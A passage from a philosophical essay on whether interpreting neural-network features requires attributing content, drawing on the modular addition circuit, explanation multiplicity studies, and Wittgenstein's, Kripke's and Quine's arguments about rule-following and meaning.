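On this circle alone, 15 scores almost as well as 7, because eight steps of 44.6 degrees make nearly a full turn. The other circles distinguish 15 from 7. The scores with all five circles weighted equally are as follows.

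| Candidate answer | Score on the circle *k* = 14 | Total over five circles |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 0.998 | 1.40 |

The real network gives the circles somewhat different weights, but a weighted sum of these five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in its scores.

The strongest evidence comes from ablation, which means removing part of a network's computation and observing the effect. Nanda and colleagues measured the effect on the loss, a number that is lower when the network gives the right answer a higher probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful. When the researchers removed the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the five sines and five cosines, the network did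 worse than random guessing.

They also tested the intermediate steps of the computation. For 433 of the 512 neurons, they replaced the activation with a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Accuracy did not change, and the loss rose by only 3%. They left the other 79 neurons unchanged, so the formulas do not cover everything, but this is good evidence that the explanation matches the steps as well as the answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite it as an example of explanatory faithfulness.

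The explanation also allowed Nanda and colleagues to learn something about training that they could not have learned from the network's answers. The network memorised its training pairs early but only began to do well on new pairs much later, a delay called grokking. The researchers measured how well the network did with the five frequencies alone and found that the circuit for adding on circles had been forming for thousands of rounds of training before performance on new pairs improved. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the case to show that this kind of research can explain how networks learn algorithms as well as how they run them.

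### Whether the circles are about anything

One can state this whole explanation without saying what any internal state is about. "The values in this direction follow cos(*wn*)" describes some numbers, just as "the orbit is an ellipse" describes a path. The orbit is not about ellipses, and a different shape would not be an error. Someone who knows the formulas can predict the effect of removing a frequency without running the network, which is roughly what de Regt asks for. The formulas are also far shorter than the weights, as Wilkenfeld would want.

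Even the word "addition" depends on how people use the network. Suppose someone renames the tokens so that the token for *n* stands for the remainder of 4ⁿ after division by 227. Multiplying 4ᵃ by 4ᵇ gives 4ᵃ⁺ᵇ, and the remainders repeat every 113 steps, so the same network now multiplies. No weight has changed, and the explanation in terms of circles is as good as before. What the tokens stand for determines whether we should call the network an adder or a multiplier, but it doesn't affect how the network computes its output token from its input tokens.

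Researchers supply the mathematical concepts. The network contains lists of numbers that follow a cosine, but no definition of one. Nanda and colleagues noticed the pattern by applying a Fourier transform, a standard method for rewriting data as a sum of waves. A researcher who had never heard of waves might have studied the 512 neurons for a long time without seeing it. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, call Fourier transforms elegant but specific to modular addition, so a different task may call for different mathematics. Mathematicians share a practice that determines what counts as a cosine, but the network need not take part in that practice for its numbers to follow one.

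Defenders of Premise 1 can reply that researchers do talk about content here. Nanda and colleagues say the network forms a "representation" of *a* + *b*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who think networks compute with representations, adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. An activation represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the network uses that information, and if intervening on the activation can make the network treat an input as having the property when it does not.

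The directions for *a* + *b* clearly meet the first two conditions. They would probably meet the third too, because the network should answer 8 if researchers replaced the values for 100 + 20 with those for 100 + 21. But we can already predict that answer from the formulas. We could attribute content to the state and say that it now misrepresents the sum, but this adds a judgement about what the state ought to be doing, and we can explain the answer without that judgement.

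### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that they do not all use the same method. A standard transformer adds angles as Nanda and colleagues described, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm. Attention, which moves information between tokens, helps it multiply coordinates. When the researchers fixed attention at a constant value, the network learned a different method, which they call the pizza algorithm.

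The pizza algorithm also puts the numbers on circles, but then takes the midpoint between *a* and *b*. On an ordinary clock face, 12 + 2, 11 + 3 and 9 + 5 all equal 2 modulo 12, and the midpoints of all three pairs lie on the line from 1 to 7. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint, like finding which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on. The method fails for 10 + 4, because those numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross.

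The formulas reflect this weakness. The clock algorithm gives the answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), while the pizza algorithm gives it

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

and the extra factor shrinks towards zero as *a* and *b* approach opposite sides of the circle. When the researchers left the constant-attention network with only one of its circles, it failed at certain differences between *a* and *b*, as the formula predicts. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores on a single circle, and the clock formula for about 75%. The full network uses several circles, so that one can make up for the weak spots of another, and answers every sum correctly.

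Both networks are perfectly accurate, so accuracy can't distinguish them. Labeling a state "the sum of *a* and *b*" wouldn't help much either, because the label would fit both networks equally well. The networks differ in how they compute the sum, and explaining that difference requires the formulas. At least for arithmetic, knowing what a state is about seems neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding the mechanism.

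Formulas are not always so easy to find. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later detailed analysis.

### Thousands of explanations for one network

The clock and the pizza explain different networks. It would be more worrying if many incompatible explanations fitted the same network, because then passing the usual tests would not show that an explanation was the right one.

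In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a logical function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether either "the first but not the second" or "the second but not the first" is true.

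The researchers first listed the network's circuits (subsets of its neurons and connections) and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, such as AND or OR, consistent with the neuron's activations. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tested whether changing a step in the algorithm had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons. They tried only two of the 56 algorithms they had listed for XOR, and found 159 ways of matching them to the network that passed the test perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

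Larger networks had even more explanations. As the number of neurons in each hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. The researchers also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

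One of the replies Méloux and colleagues discuss is that uniqueness does not matter as long as an explanation helps people predict and control the network. Williams and colleagues similarly reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Physicists, for example, have two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things but make the same predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would find this reply harder to accept, because they hold that each network has a unique ideal explanation in terms of its learned structure. They argue that an explanation that successfully predicts the activations at every layer is probably close to the ideal one, because otherwise its success would be a miracle.

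Another reply is to make the tests stricter. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in these experiments, and it is hard to see why one extra neuron should make an explanation false. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out. I think stricter testing helps explain why the modular addition result looks so much more secure. An interpretation of the XOR network only had to sort each neuron's activations into zeros and ones, which left a lot of freedom. The formulas for modular addition had to match the actual values of hundreds of neurons, although other formulas might also fit.

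How freely an algorithm may be matched to a network also matters in principle. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) replies that when we sense that a network does not "really" implement an algorithm, we are sensing that the algorithm would not explain the network well, and that good explanations suit the goals and limits of the people who use them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that an all-or-nothing test of whether an algorithm matches a network does not allow for explanations that are partly right. If so, which explanation is best depends partly on the researchers, but the network does not need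 to share their standards.

Many of the rival circuits may be versions of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models. Given a sequence such as A B C D, then other tokens, then A B C again, the model has to predict D. Circuits found with rare tokens looked different from circuits found with common ones, but they worked about equally well on each other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

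Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found less agreement when he varied the method of analysis instead of the inputs. He studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. He ran a standard set of tools with thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published work. The median pair of resulting circuits shared only 4% of their connections. The most common result located the behaviour mainly in the early layers, and the second most common located it in the late layers.

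Mahale tested whether these circuits were one mechanism in different forms and concluded that they were not, because they did not tend to get the same sentences right. Some of the disagreement arose simply because a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and circuits that small barely did the task, being right only about half the time. But even among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs differed in their layers. These differences were about where the computation happens and involved no claims about meaning, so leaving content out of an explanation does not guarantee that researchers will agree on it.

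In the 2026 conference talk *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?*, Stein argues that central examples in the field are not mechanistic explanations. A mechanistic explanation requires a system that decomposes into components with their own functions. Some philosophers think that systems with a sufficiently complex structure do not, and Stein argues that neural networks are probably among them. The modular addition network does seem to decompose, since most of its neurons each handle a single frequency, but it is tiny and has only one task. If Stein is right about larger networks, researchers may still understand them through some other kind of explanation. That would not rescue Premise 1 unless that kind of explanation had to mention content.

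### From arithmetic to language

Some steps in a language model are like arithmetic. The copying task, for example, can be described as a rule about positions: find where the current sequence appeared before, and repeat the token that came next. Makou and colleagues chose the task partly because meaning plays so little role in it. Premise 1 is no more convincing here than it is for modular addition.

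Other steps are hard to explain without named concepts. Researchers can calculate the strength of Sonnet's bridge direction exactly from an activation, but nobody has a formula for which inputs will make it active, other than running the model. The short description is that the inputs are about the Golden Gate Bridge. An English sentence, a Japanese sentence and a photograph may have nothing else obvious in common. Kästner and Crook describe a similar case in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Researchers could explain this once they had found neurons that respond to both pictures and words, but one needs the concept of a phone to see why a picture of a phone and the word "phone" belong together.

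The addition network looked opaque until someone thought to describe it with Fourier transforms, and someone may eventually find a similar mathematical description of the steps a model takes in processing text about bridges. Until then, explanations of such steps have to use concepts like "bridge" and "phone".

This supports Premise 1 only in a weak form. A cautious researcher can say that a direction is usually active on texts about the bridge without saying that the direction itself is about anything. She is using a human concept to sort the inputs, much as Nanda and colleagues used one to describe the numbers. People who talk about bridges already have standards for what counts as a text about one, and those standards are enough for many of her predictions and interventions.

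A mechanistic explanation without named concepts is not enough when the researcher wants to know whether the model has made a mistake, because only a state with content can be mistaken. It is also not enough for the auditor who read "graded exercise" off a model's activations. Nobody in the conversation had mentioned graders, so the phrase cannot simply describe the text. If the phrase is correct, it describes what the model took the conversation to be. An explanation of the model's behaviour that relies on this has to attribute content to an internal state, and the auditor needs to know what would make that attribution correct.

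## Why a concept might need a shared practice

The auditor who reads "graded exercise" off a model's activations needs something that would make the description right or wrong. According to Premise 2, the concept must have a standard of correct application. The argument for this comes from *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, which points out that "table" is a word and not a squiggle because some uses of it are clearly correct and others clearly incorrect.

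Premise 2 needs only the claim that some applications of a word are correct and others are not, which hardly anyone disputes. Philosophers do dispute whether meaning also determines how speakers *ought* to use a word, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains. Saul Kripke thought that it does, while Kathrin Glüer, Åsa Wikforss and others deny it.

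Premise 3, that such standards exist only in a shared practice, is much harder to support. The arguments for it come from Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), W. V. O. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960) and Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). People often treat these arguments as one, but they have different conclusions.

### Continuing a series

In section 185 of the *Investigations*, a pupil has learned to write out a series by adding 2. He does well up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, he replies that he went on in the same way. She cannot refute him with her examples, because they all stopped at 1,000. She could explain the rule in other words, but he might take them to mean "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that". An explanation of how to apply a rule is another rule that he can misapply.

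Wittgenstein argues that people can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that they show this grasp in what they do once trained. If following a rule always meant interpreting it first, the explanations would never end, and any behaviour would fit any rule on some interpretation. He states this paradox in section 201 and immediately calls it a misunderstanding. Grasping a rule without interpreting it relies on people reacting alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* notes that most children, unlike cats, look where someone points. In section 242, Wittgenstein makes this kind of agreement a condition of communication.

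So the pupil is wrong because there is an established way of adding 2 and he departs from it. His impression that he went on in the same way does not make him right. In section 202 Wittgenstein concludes that thinking one is following a rule is different from following it, and that nobody can follow a rule "privately".

### A diary that nobody else could read

Starting in section 243, Wittgenstein considers a language whose words refer to sensations that only the speaker can know. Nobody else could ever learn this language, so it differs from a secret code or the shorthand in Samuel Pepys's diary, which other people eventually read.

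In section 258 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, a man has a sensation and writes "S" in his diary, intending to write it again whenever the sensation returns. He can't define "S" in other words, so he concentrates on the sensation as he writes. Some days later he writes "S" again, which raises the question of what it means this time.

If the diarist's sign means whatever he is feeling as he writes it, he cannot make a mistake. In Wittgenstein's words, "whatever is going to seem correct to me is correct", and so it makes no sense to talk about correctness. If the sign instead means the sensation he named the first time, he must have succeeded in naming something then, and his only evidence is his impression that he did. Wittgenstein compares checking this impression against itself to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its reports are true.

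The difficulty is that the man may never have given "S" a meaning that he could later remember or forget. Many commentators have taken the problem to be unreliable memory, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects that reading, since memory can fail with public words too.

In section 270 the diarist discovers that whenever he writes "S", an instrument shows that his blood pressure has risen. Now "S" has a use. He can tell without the instrument that his blood pressure is rising, and he can be wrong about it. But "S" now means something like "my blood pressure is rising", which other people can check.

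Anyone who has a neural network's weights can calculate how active a direction is, so directions are publicly measurable from the start, as the blood pressure is. The private language argument therefore does not refute feature labels, but it does rule out saying that a direction is about whatever makes it active. The direction could then never be wrong, just as the diarist could never be wrong if "S" meant whatever he was feeling.

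### Plus and quus

Kripke offered his book as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", and many Wittgenstein scholars think it is a different argument. Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" she has always meant *quus*:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

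Every sum she has ever done fits both functions, so the sceptic asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus rather than the other function. He is not suggesting that mathematicians are wrong about addition.

He lets her consult all her past behaviour and everything that has gone through her mind. He concludes that if she still cannot find the fact, it does not exist. She might say that she learned a general method, such as combining two piles of marbles and counting them. But by "count" she could have meant something that differs from counting when the piles are large. A feeling or a mental image would not settle what she meant either, since she could have had the same one while meaning quus.

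Her dispositions look more promising because they include what she would answer to sums nobody has set her, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three problems with appealing to them. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them. People also have dispositions to make mistakes. Smith, who never carries, answers 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions determine what she means, she is correctly computing some other function rather than adding badly. Finally, the sceptic wants to know what she *should* answer, whereas a disposition concerns what she *would* answer.

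Kripke's own solution accepts that there is no such fact about the woman. Other people can say that she means addition as long as her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in simple cases. This is the most direct support for Premise 3, because without the community's tests no one could talk about correct and incorrect answers.

Kripke's sceptical argument supports the practice requirement less than it seems to. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic concludes that no fact about a speaker's behaviour, mind or *social life* determines what she means. A community, like an individual, has only ever done finitely many sums. Wright (1984) holds that the community ultimately does no better than the private diarist when it comes to objective meaning. So someone who relies on Kripke can explain when researchers are entitled to use a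 label, but not what makes it true, however many people or models share the practice.

### Rabbits and their parts

Quine imagined a linguist translating a language that no outsider has studied. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word might instead apply to brief stages of a rabbit's life, or to parts still attached to a rabbit. These are present whenever a rabbit is, so the speaker would say "gavagai" on exactly the same occasions whichever meaning was right. *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (2014) stresses that Quine cared less about how many candidate meanings there are than about some being in principle impossible to tell apart.

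The linguist could point to a rabbit's ear and then its foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, but she first has to translate "the same as". If she translates the speaker's expression as "belongs with", a "yes" is compatible with "gavagai" meaning "rabbit part". Quine concludes that no translation is uniquely correct.

Quine's case differs from Kripke's, where plus and quus give different answers to 68 + 57. Speakers would say "gavagai" on the same occasions whether it meant "rabbit" or "attached rabbit part". Quine's argument is therefore also a reason to doubt that a shared practice will settle what a model's concepts are, since the linguist could live among the speakers for years, hunting rabbits and accepting correction, and still have several translations that work. *Concept Alignment* (2024) raises this problem for people and AI systems, suggesting that taking part in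 a language game may not be enough for one participant to acquire the concept the other intends.

### Two labels for one direction

Imagine a researcher tests a direction in a language model on 1,000 texts. It is active on the 100 texts about wolves and inactive on the other 900, none of which mentions huskies. She labels the direction "wolf". Her colleague suggests "wolf or husky", which also fits all 1,000 texts.

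Real labels have the same kind of rivals. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) describes a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. One could say it follows a rule about pointy and floppy ears, or one about slitted and round pupils. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that Sonnet's bridge direction might have been a direction for bridges or for famous landmarks. Its strongest activations were evidence against both labels.

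The researcher therefore collects 200 texts about huskies. The number of mistakes she attributes to the model depends on her label.

| Husky texts on which the direction is active | Mistakes if it is about wolves | Mistakes if it is about wolves or huskies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0 | 200 misses |
| 60 of 200 | 60 false alarms | 140 misses |
| 200 of 200 | 200 false alarms | 0 |

Suppose the result is 60, and these are exactly the texts about huskies pulling sledges, while the other 140 are about pets. She has learned something useful, because she can now predict what the direction will do with a new text about huskies. But either the model mistakes sledge dogs for wolves, or it has a concept that covers all huskies and fails to recognise most of them. Smith's 28 is a similar case.

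The researcher might choose the label that attributes fewer mistakes, much as Donald Davidson thought an interpreter has to assume that speakers are mostly right. That label is "wolf", with 60 mistakes against 140 for "wolf or husky". But the result depends on which texts she happened to collect. If she had collected 180 texts about sledge dogs and the same 140 about pets, "wolf" would have 180 mistakes and "wolf or husky" would still have 140.

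She could also change the label to "wolf or sledge dog", which leaves no mistakes. This may well be the best label. But if she responds to every surprise by changing the label, nothing the direction does will count as an error, and she will be in the same position as the diarist.

More data would settle many other disputes. If all the wolf texts had been set in winter, a text about wolves in summer would help to separate "wolf" from "snow". But no data would separate "wolf" from "attached wolf part", or from a quus-style label such as "wolf in texts short enough for the model to process, and teapot in longer ones". These rivals hardly matter in practice, since they all lead to the same predictions about the model, but whether the model is mistaken about sledge dogs matters at least to someone who wants to know what it represents them as.

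Researchers can do a lot without an answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature as a structure whose activation is "predictive of, and causally relevant to", the presence or expression of a concept. The researcher needs only the ordinary standards for what counts as a wolf to test whether the direction predicts wolves and whether turning it up makes the model write about them. The definition doesn't require her to decide whether the 60 sledge-dog texts are errors.

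### When the weights are open to view

Kripke's sceptic allowed the woman to consult every fact about herself, but only in a thought experiment. Researchers actually have all of a neural network's weights, and they can run the network on any input, including ones it has never received.

This largely solves the problem that dispositions are finite. Simon Blackburn had replied to Kripke that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it will never get there, and that a person might similarly be disposed to add numbers she will never reach. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could be the same on Alpha Centauri, whereas the person might need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. This difficulty doesn't arise for a network, because it only accepts inputs up to a certain length. With 50,000 tokens there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of a thousand tokens, a number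 with 4,699 digits. Nobody will run them all, but the weights determine what the network does with each. The sceptic can still invent labels that differ only on texts too long for the network, but choosing between them doesn't change any prediction about the network.

The problem of error remains, because when the direction is active on a text about sledge dogs, the network has done what its weights determine. Jared Warren has tried to solve the problem for people by counting only the answers they would give in normal conditions, such as when they are not drunk or exhausted. That doesn't help here, because the network responds to sledge dogs in normal conditions. Likewise, running the modular addition network on every pair of numbers would not settle whether it is an adder or a multiplier.

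In a 1984 lecture, Kripke used machines to argue against functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do, like the steps of a computer program. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reports the argument from a transcript. Suppose that a calculator multiplies. Like every physical machine, it will occasionally go wrong and eventually break down. Burgess defines "nultiplication" as a function that gives the product of two numbers if both are smaller than some enormous *N*, and zero otherwise. What makes the machine a multiplier and not a nultiplier?

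Whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on what it is supposed to do, so we can't establish that it is a multiplier by saying it would always give the product if it did not malfunction. The same jam in the gears might be a fault in a multiplier but normal operation in a machine built for another purpose. A physical description can show that a machine is malfunctioning *as an implementation of a given program*, but not which program it is supposed to implement. For ordinary calculators, we rely on their designers' intentions. Kripke argued that if a machine had fallen from the sky, nothing about it would determine which program it was supposed to implement.

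*Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2012) treats this as a consequence of Kripke's case against dispositions. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* replies that the usual definition of computing a function, applied to physical machines, already avoids the objection without being circular. *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View* accepts Kripke's argument and extends it to physical computers, but does not settle which user of a computer gets to stipulate what the computer is for.

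One can now ask a language model whether it is multiplying or nultiplying, which Burgess remarks one cannot do with a machine. But the model's answer would only raise the question of what "multiplying" means in that answer, and Burgess admits that his own answer would raise the same question.

Kripke's argument is convincing about the hardware a network runs on. A company copies one file of weights to thousands of chips and intends each chip to carry out the same arithmetic, so a chip that gets a multiplication wrong has malfunctioned. But nobody intended anything about the wolf direction. Engineers chose the objective of predicting the next token, and training adjusted the weights to meet it. Similarly, a breeder can select dogs for speed without knowing about the enzymes that make them fast.

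The objective does provide some standard. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a language model's internal states are correct or incorrect only in so far as they help to model the training text, not according to whether they are true of the world. By that standard, the direction may be working well when it responds to sledge dogs. Texts about sledge dogs and wolves both tend to mention packs, snow and howling, so treating them alike might improve the model's predictions. But the direction could be useful under either label, so its usefulness doesn't show which label is correct.

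Beckmann and Queloz describe two ways in which a feature could meet a stricter standard. On one view, it is enough that people assess how the model applies a concept, which they do both in training and in use. On the other, training gives an internal state the *function* of representing something, because training, like natural selection, keeps what works. Kripke would have resisted the comparison. On Burgess's account of his position, a Darwinian can say that the heart pumps blood, but not that it is *for* pumping blood, because nobody designed it. Training is a less clear case than evolution because people did choose what to select for, but they chose it for the model's output, not its internal states. Unless selection can give purposes to parts that nobody had in mind, training does not give the wolf direction a function.

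### Are some meanings more natural than others?

David Lewis thought the sceptic's question has an obvious answer. Someone who adds goes on in the same way when the numbers get big, while someone who "quadds" starts doing something different. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) he defended this by arguing that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that they group things that really are alike. When someone's use of a word fits two properties equally well, the word refers by default to the more natural one, so "green" means green rather than "green before the year 2100 and blue afterwards".

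Applied to the direction, this favours "wolf" over "wolf or sledge dog" and, presumably, over "attached wolf part". It would also provide a standard by which the 60 false alarms count as errors, even if no one took part in a practice.

Some of the usual objections to Lewis are weaker for interpretability than for people. A woman who adds 68 and 57 knows what she means by "plus" without working out which function is most natural, so Lewis's account seems to leave her knowledge unexplained. Researchers have no such direct knowledge of what a direction is about and have to infer it anyway. Boghossian's objection is more serious. He sees no single notion of naturalness that would cover both properties like green and mathematical functions like addition.

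It is also hard to say which categories are natural for a network. "Wolf or sledge dog" looks like an arbitrary combination because it takes three extra words of English, but animals that run in packs over snow might be a good category for predicting text. Lewis thought naturalness was objective, so on his view it would not vary with what helps the network predict text. But then the most natural label may not be the one that best explains what the network does.

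*Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) gives a mathematical version of going on in the same way, for functions on lists. The function has to give the same result whether we delete certain items before applying it or afterwards. Suppose a program has turned [2, 3] into [3, 2], and we want to know what it should do with [2, 4, 3]. If it returns [3, 4, 2], deleting the 4 leaves [3, 2], as it should. If it returns [2, 4, 3], deleting the 4 leaves [2, 3], which contradicts the earlier result. So the test selects reversal and excludes a quus-like rival. But it also excludes some sensible rules, such as "keep the first half of the list", so someone has to decide that this is the kind of sameness that matters.

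### What people have claimed about AI

Most of the work that applies these arguments to AI concerns the words models produce or receive, not their internal states. Some of it is about other subjects. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), for example, applies the private language remarks to consciousness.

Rémy Demichelis's *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* comes closest to interpretability. It compares engineers who study a model to Quine's linguist, and says the model is in the same position when it interprets us. If every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow, the model may take "wolf" to be our word for snow. A few pictures of wolves on grass would correct this, so the example illustrates a lack of data rather than Quine's problem, where rival translations remain possible however much data we have. Demichelis also argues that there is no rule for applying a rule, and that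 training instead uses examples to show a model what we mean. He concludes that we can hope to interpret models but never to explain them without ambiguity.

The methods he discusses in detail estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output, and do not name anything inside the network. He also says that a value of 0.42 at some neuron "means nothing". This is hard to accept as a general claim, because researchers can use a label such as "*Titanic*" to predict when a neuron will respond.

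*Asymmetric Communication* claims that in conversations between people and language models, only people enforce correctness, only people are accountable, and the standing of anything a model writes depends on what people make of it. It argues for this mainly from the considerations about rule-following and uses the private language argument only as preparation. To follow a rule, the paper argues, a system must be in a position where others can challenge it and hold it to its commitments. A model's behaviour could not show that it is in such a position, however capable it is, and neither could evidence that models can report on their own activations. The paper thus supports something like Premise 4 by how it defines a practice, although it leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a position. Its argument still allows researchers to label a direction correctly by human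 standards.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's sceptical challenge to language models. They argue that success on a finite benchmark cannot establish that a model has learned a rule, and propose testing whether it can form an abstract function and apply a procedure repeatedly. In their addition experiments, models were almost perfect on numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. The researchers tried six remedies from earlier work, and many extended the range of lengths the models could handle, but none eliminated the collapse.

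This is good evidence that the models had not learned to add in general, but it neither answers Kripke's sceptic nor supports him. The experiment measures how often models give the sum, on the assumption that the sum is the right answer. The sceptic asks what makes it the right answer, and he would ask this even if the models scored perfectly. Barman and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that a community's practice determines which answers are correct but does not explain what ability produces them. Their practical advice does apply to labels. A label that has passed on 1,000 similar texts still needs testing on texts that differ from them systematically.

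Two other papers describe practices that involve no people. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) and *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026), artificial agents develop their own signals because they are rewarded for working together. Both papers hold that the reward provides the public standard Wittgenstein asked for, since agents that misunderstand each other do worse. If so, Premise 3 could be true and machines could satisfy it by themselves. That would not help researchers much, because they might be unable to read the signals. They might also be unable to read the text passed between two models trained to turn activations into text and back, if the models came to rely on a private code. *Asymmetric Communication* denies that conventions among models are norms until people take them up. Another problem is that a finite series of rewards is compatible with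 many different meanings for a signal, just as a finite series of sums is compatible with both plus and quus.

The blogger Milco, a self-described non-expert, applies the problem of translation to a model's internal parts. Milco argues that researchers who break a network down into meaningful parts should not think they have found the network's "true meaning", because the criteria they chose determined which parts they got. The wolf direction is a small example, since the researcher's choice of texts affected which label had the fewest mistakes.

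### A community or only a regular practice

Even careful readers of Wittgenstein disagree about whether rules require a community. Kripke and Norman Malcolm thought they do. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker thought a rule requires only a regular practice, which other people *could* learn but one person might carry on alone.

The test case is a Robinson Crusoe who has been alone since birth. He cuts one kind of notch for each day he finds turtle eggs and another for each day he finds none. One day he comes back to the beach, sees that he cut the wrong notch, and corrects it. It is hard to deny that he made a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the private language argument does not rule out such a person, because he lives in a world independent of his impressions of it. The diarist has nothing like the turtle eggs to check his sign against.

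Both sides have textual support, and John Canfield has argued that they can both be right. Chess is essentially a game for two players, but someone can play against himself. In the same way, language might be essentially social and still allow a few solitary cases.

If Baker and Hacker are right, Premise 3 is too strong. A standard of correctness would need only a practice that others could share, even if no one else does. A researcher who worked alone on the wolf direction, kept records and corrected her labels would meet this condition. If Malcolm is right, she needs a community, but she already belongs to one, since millions of people use the word "wolf" and correct one another. Neither view requires the things people describe, such as wolves or Crusoe's turtles, to take part in the practice.

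A defender of the practice requirement can reply that her word "wolf" has a standard of correct use, but that the direction needs its own standard if the model is to count as mistaken about sledge dogs. Malcolm's dispute with Baker and Hacker matters less here, because both sides have in mind someone who uses signs and can correct himself, as Crusoe does when he goes back to the beach and recuts the notch. Later layers of the network respond to the direction in a regular way, but if regularity were enough, the pupil who wrote 1,004 after 1,000 could never have been wrong. The closest thing to such correction in the network's history is training, which changed the weights when predictions were poor, but no step of training checked whether the direction was active on wolves and only on wolves.

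## What could fix a feature's content without a shared practice

Even if nothing ever corrected the wolf direction, it may still be about wolves because of what activates it, what the rest of the network does with it, or how it came to exist. Each possibility has its own theory of content, and Premise 3 is false if one of these theories works for neural networks without appeal to a practice.

The double meaning of "feature" can hide the need for such a theory. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams quotes a well-known paper on circuits that uses the word both for parts of a network, which are "connected by weights", and for things in a picture, such as the "dog related features" that neurons recognise. Someone who uses the word both ways can easily think that finding a direction settles what it is about.

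### What makes a state active

According to causal theories, a state is about whatever typically causes it, while according to informational theories it is about whatever it carries information about, as smoke does about fire. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers rely on this idea when they conclude that a unit represents cats because it usually fires in response to them.

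Error is hard for these theories to explain. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that information, in the philosopher Fred Dretske's sense, has to be true. A state carries the information that there is a wolf only if there is one, so if content were simply information, no state could be wrong. If the state only has to make a wolf more likely, errors are possible but hard to identify. The wolf direction is an even more reliable sign of "wolf or sledge dog" than of "wolf", and if its content is "wolf or sledge dog", its response to sledge dogs is correct.

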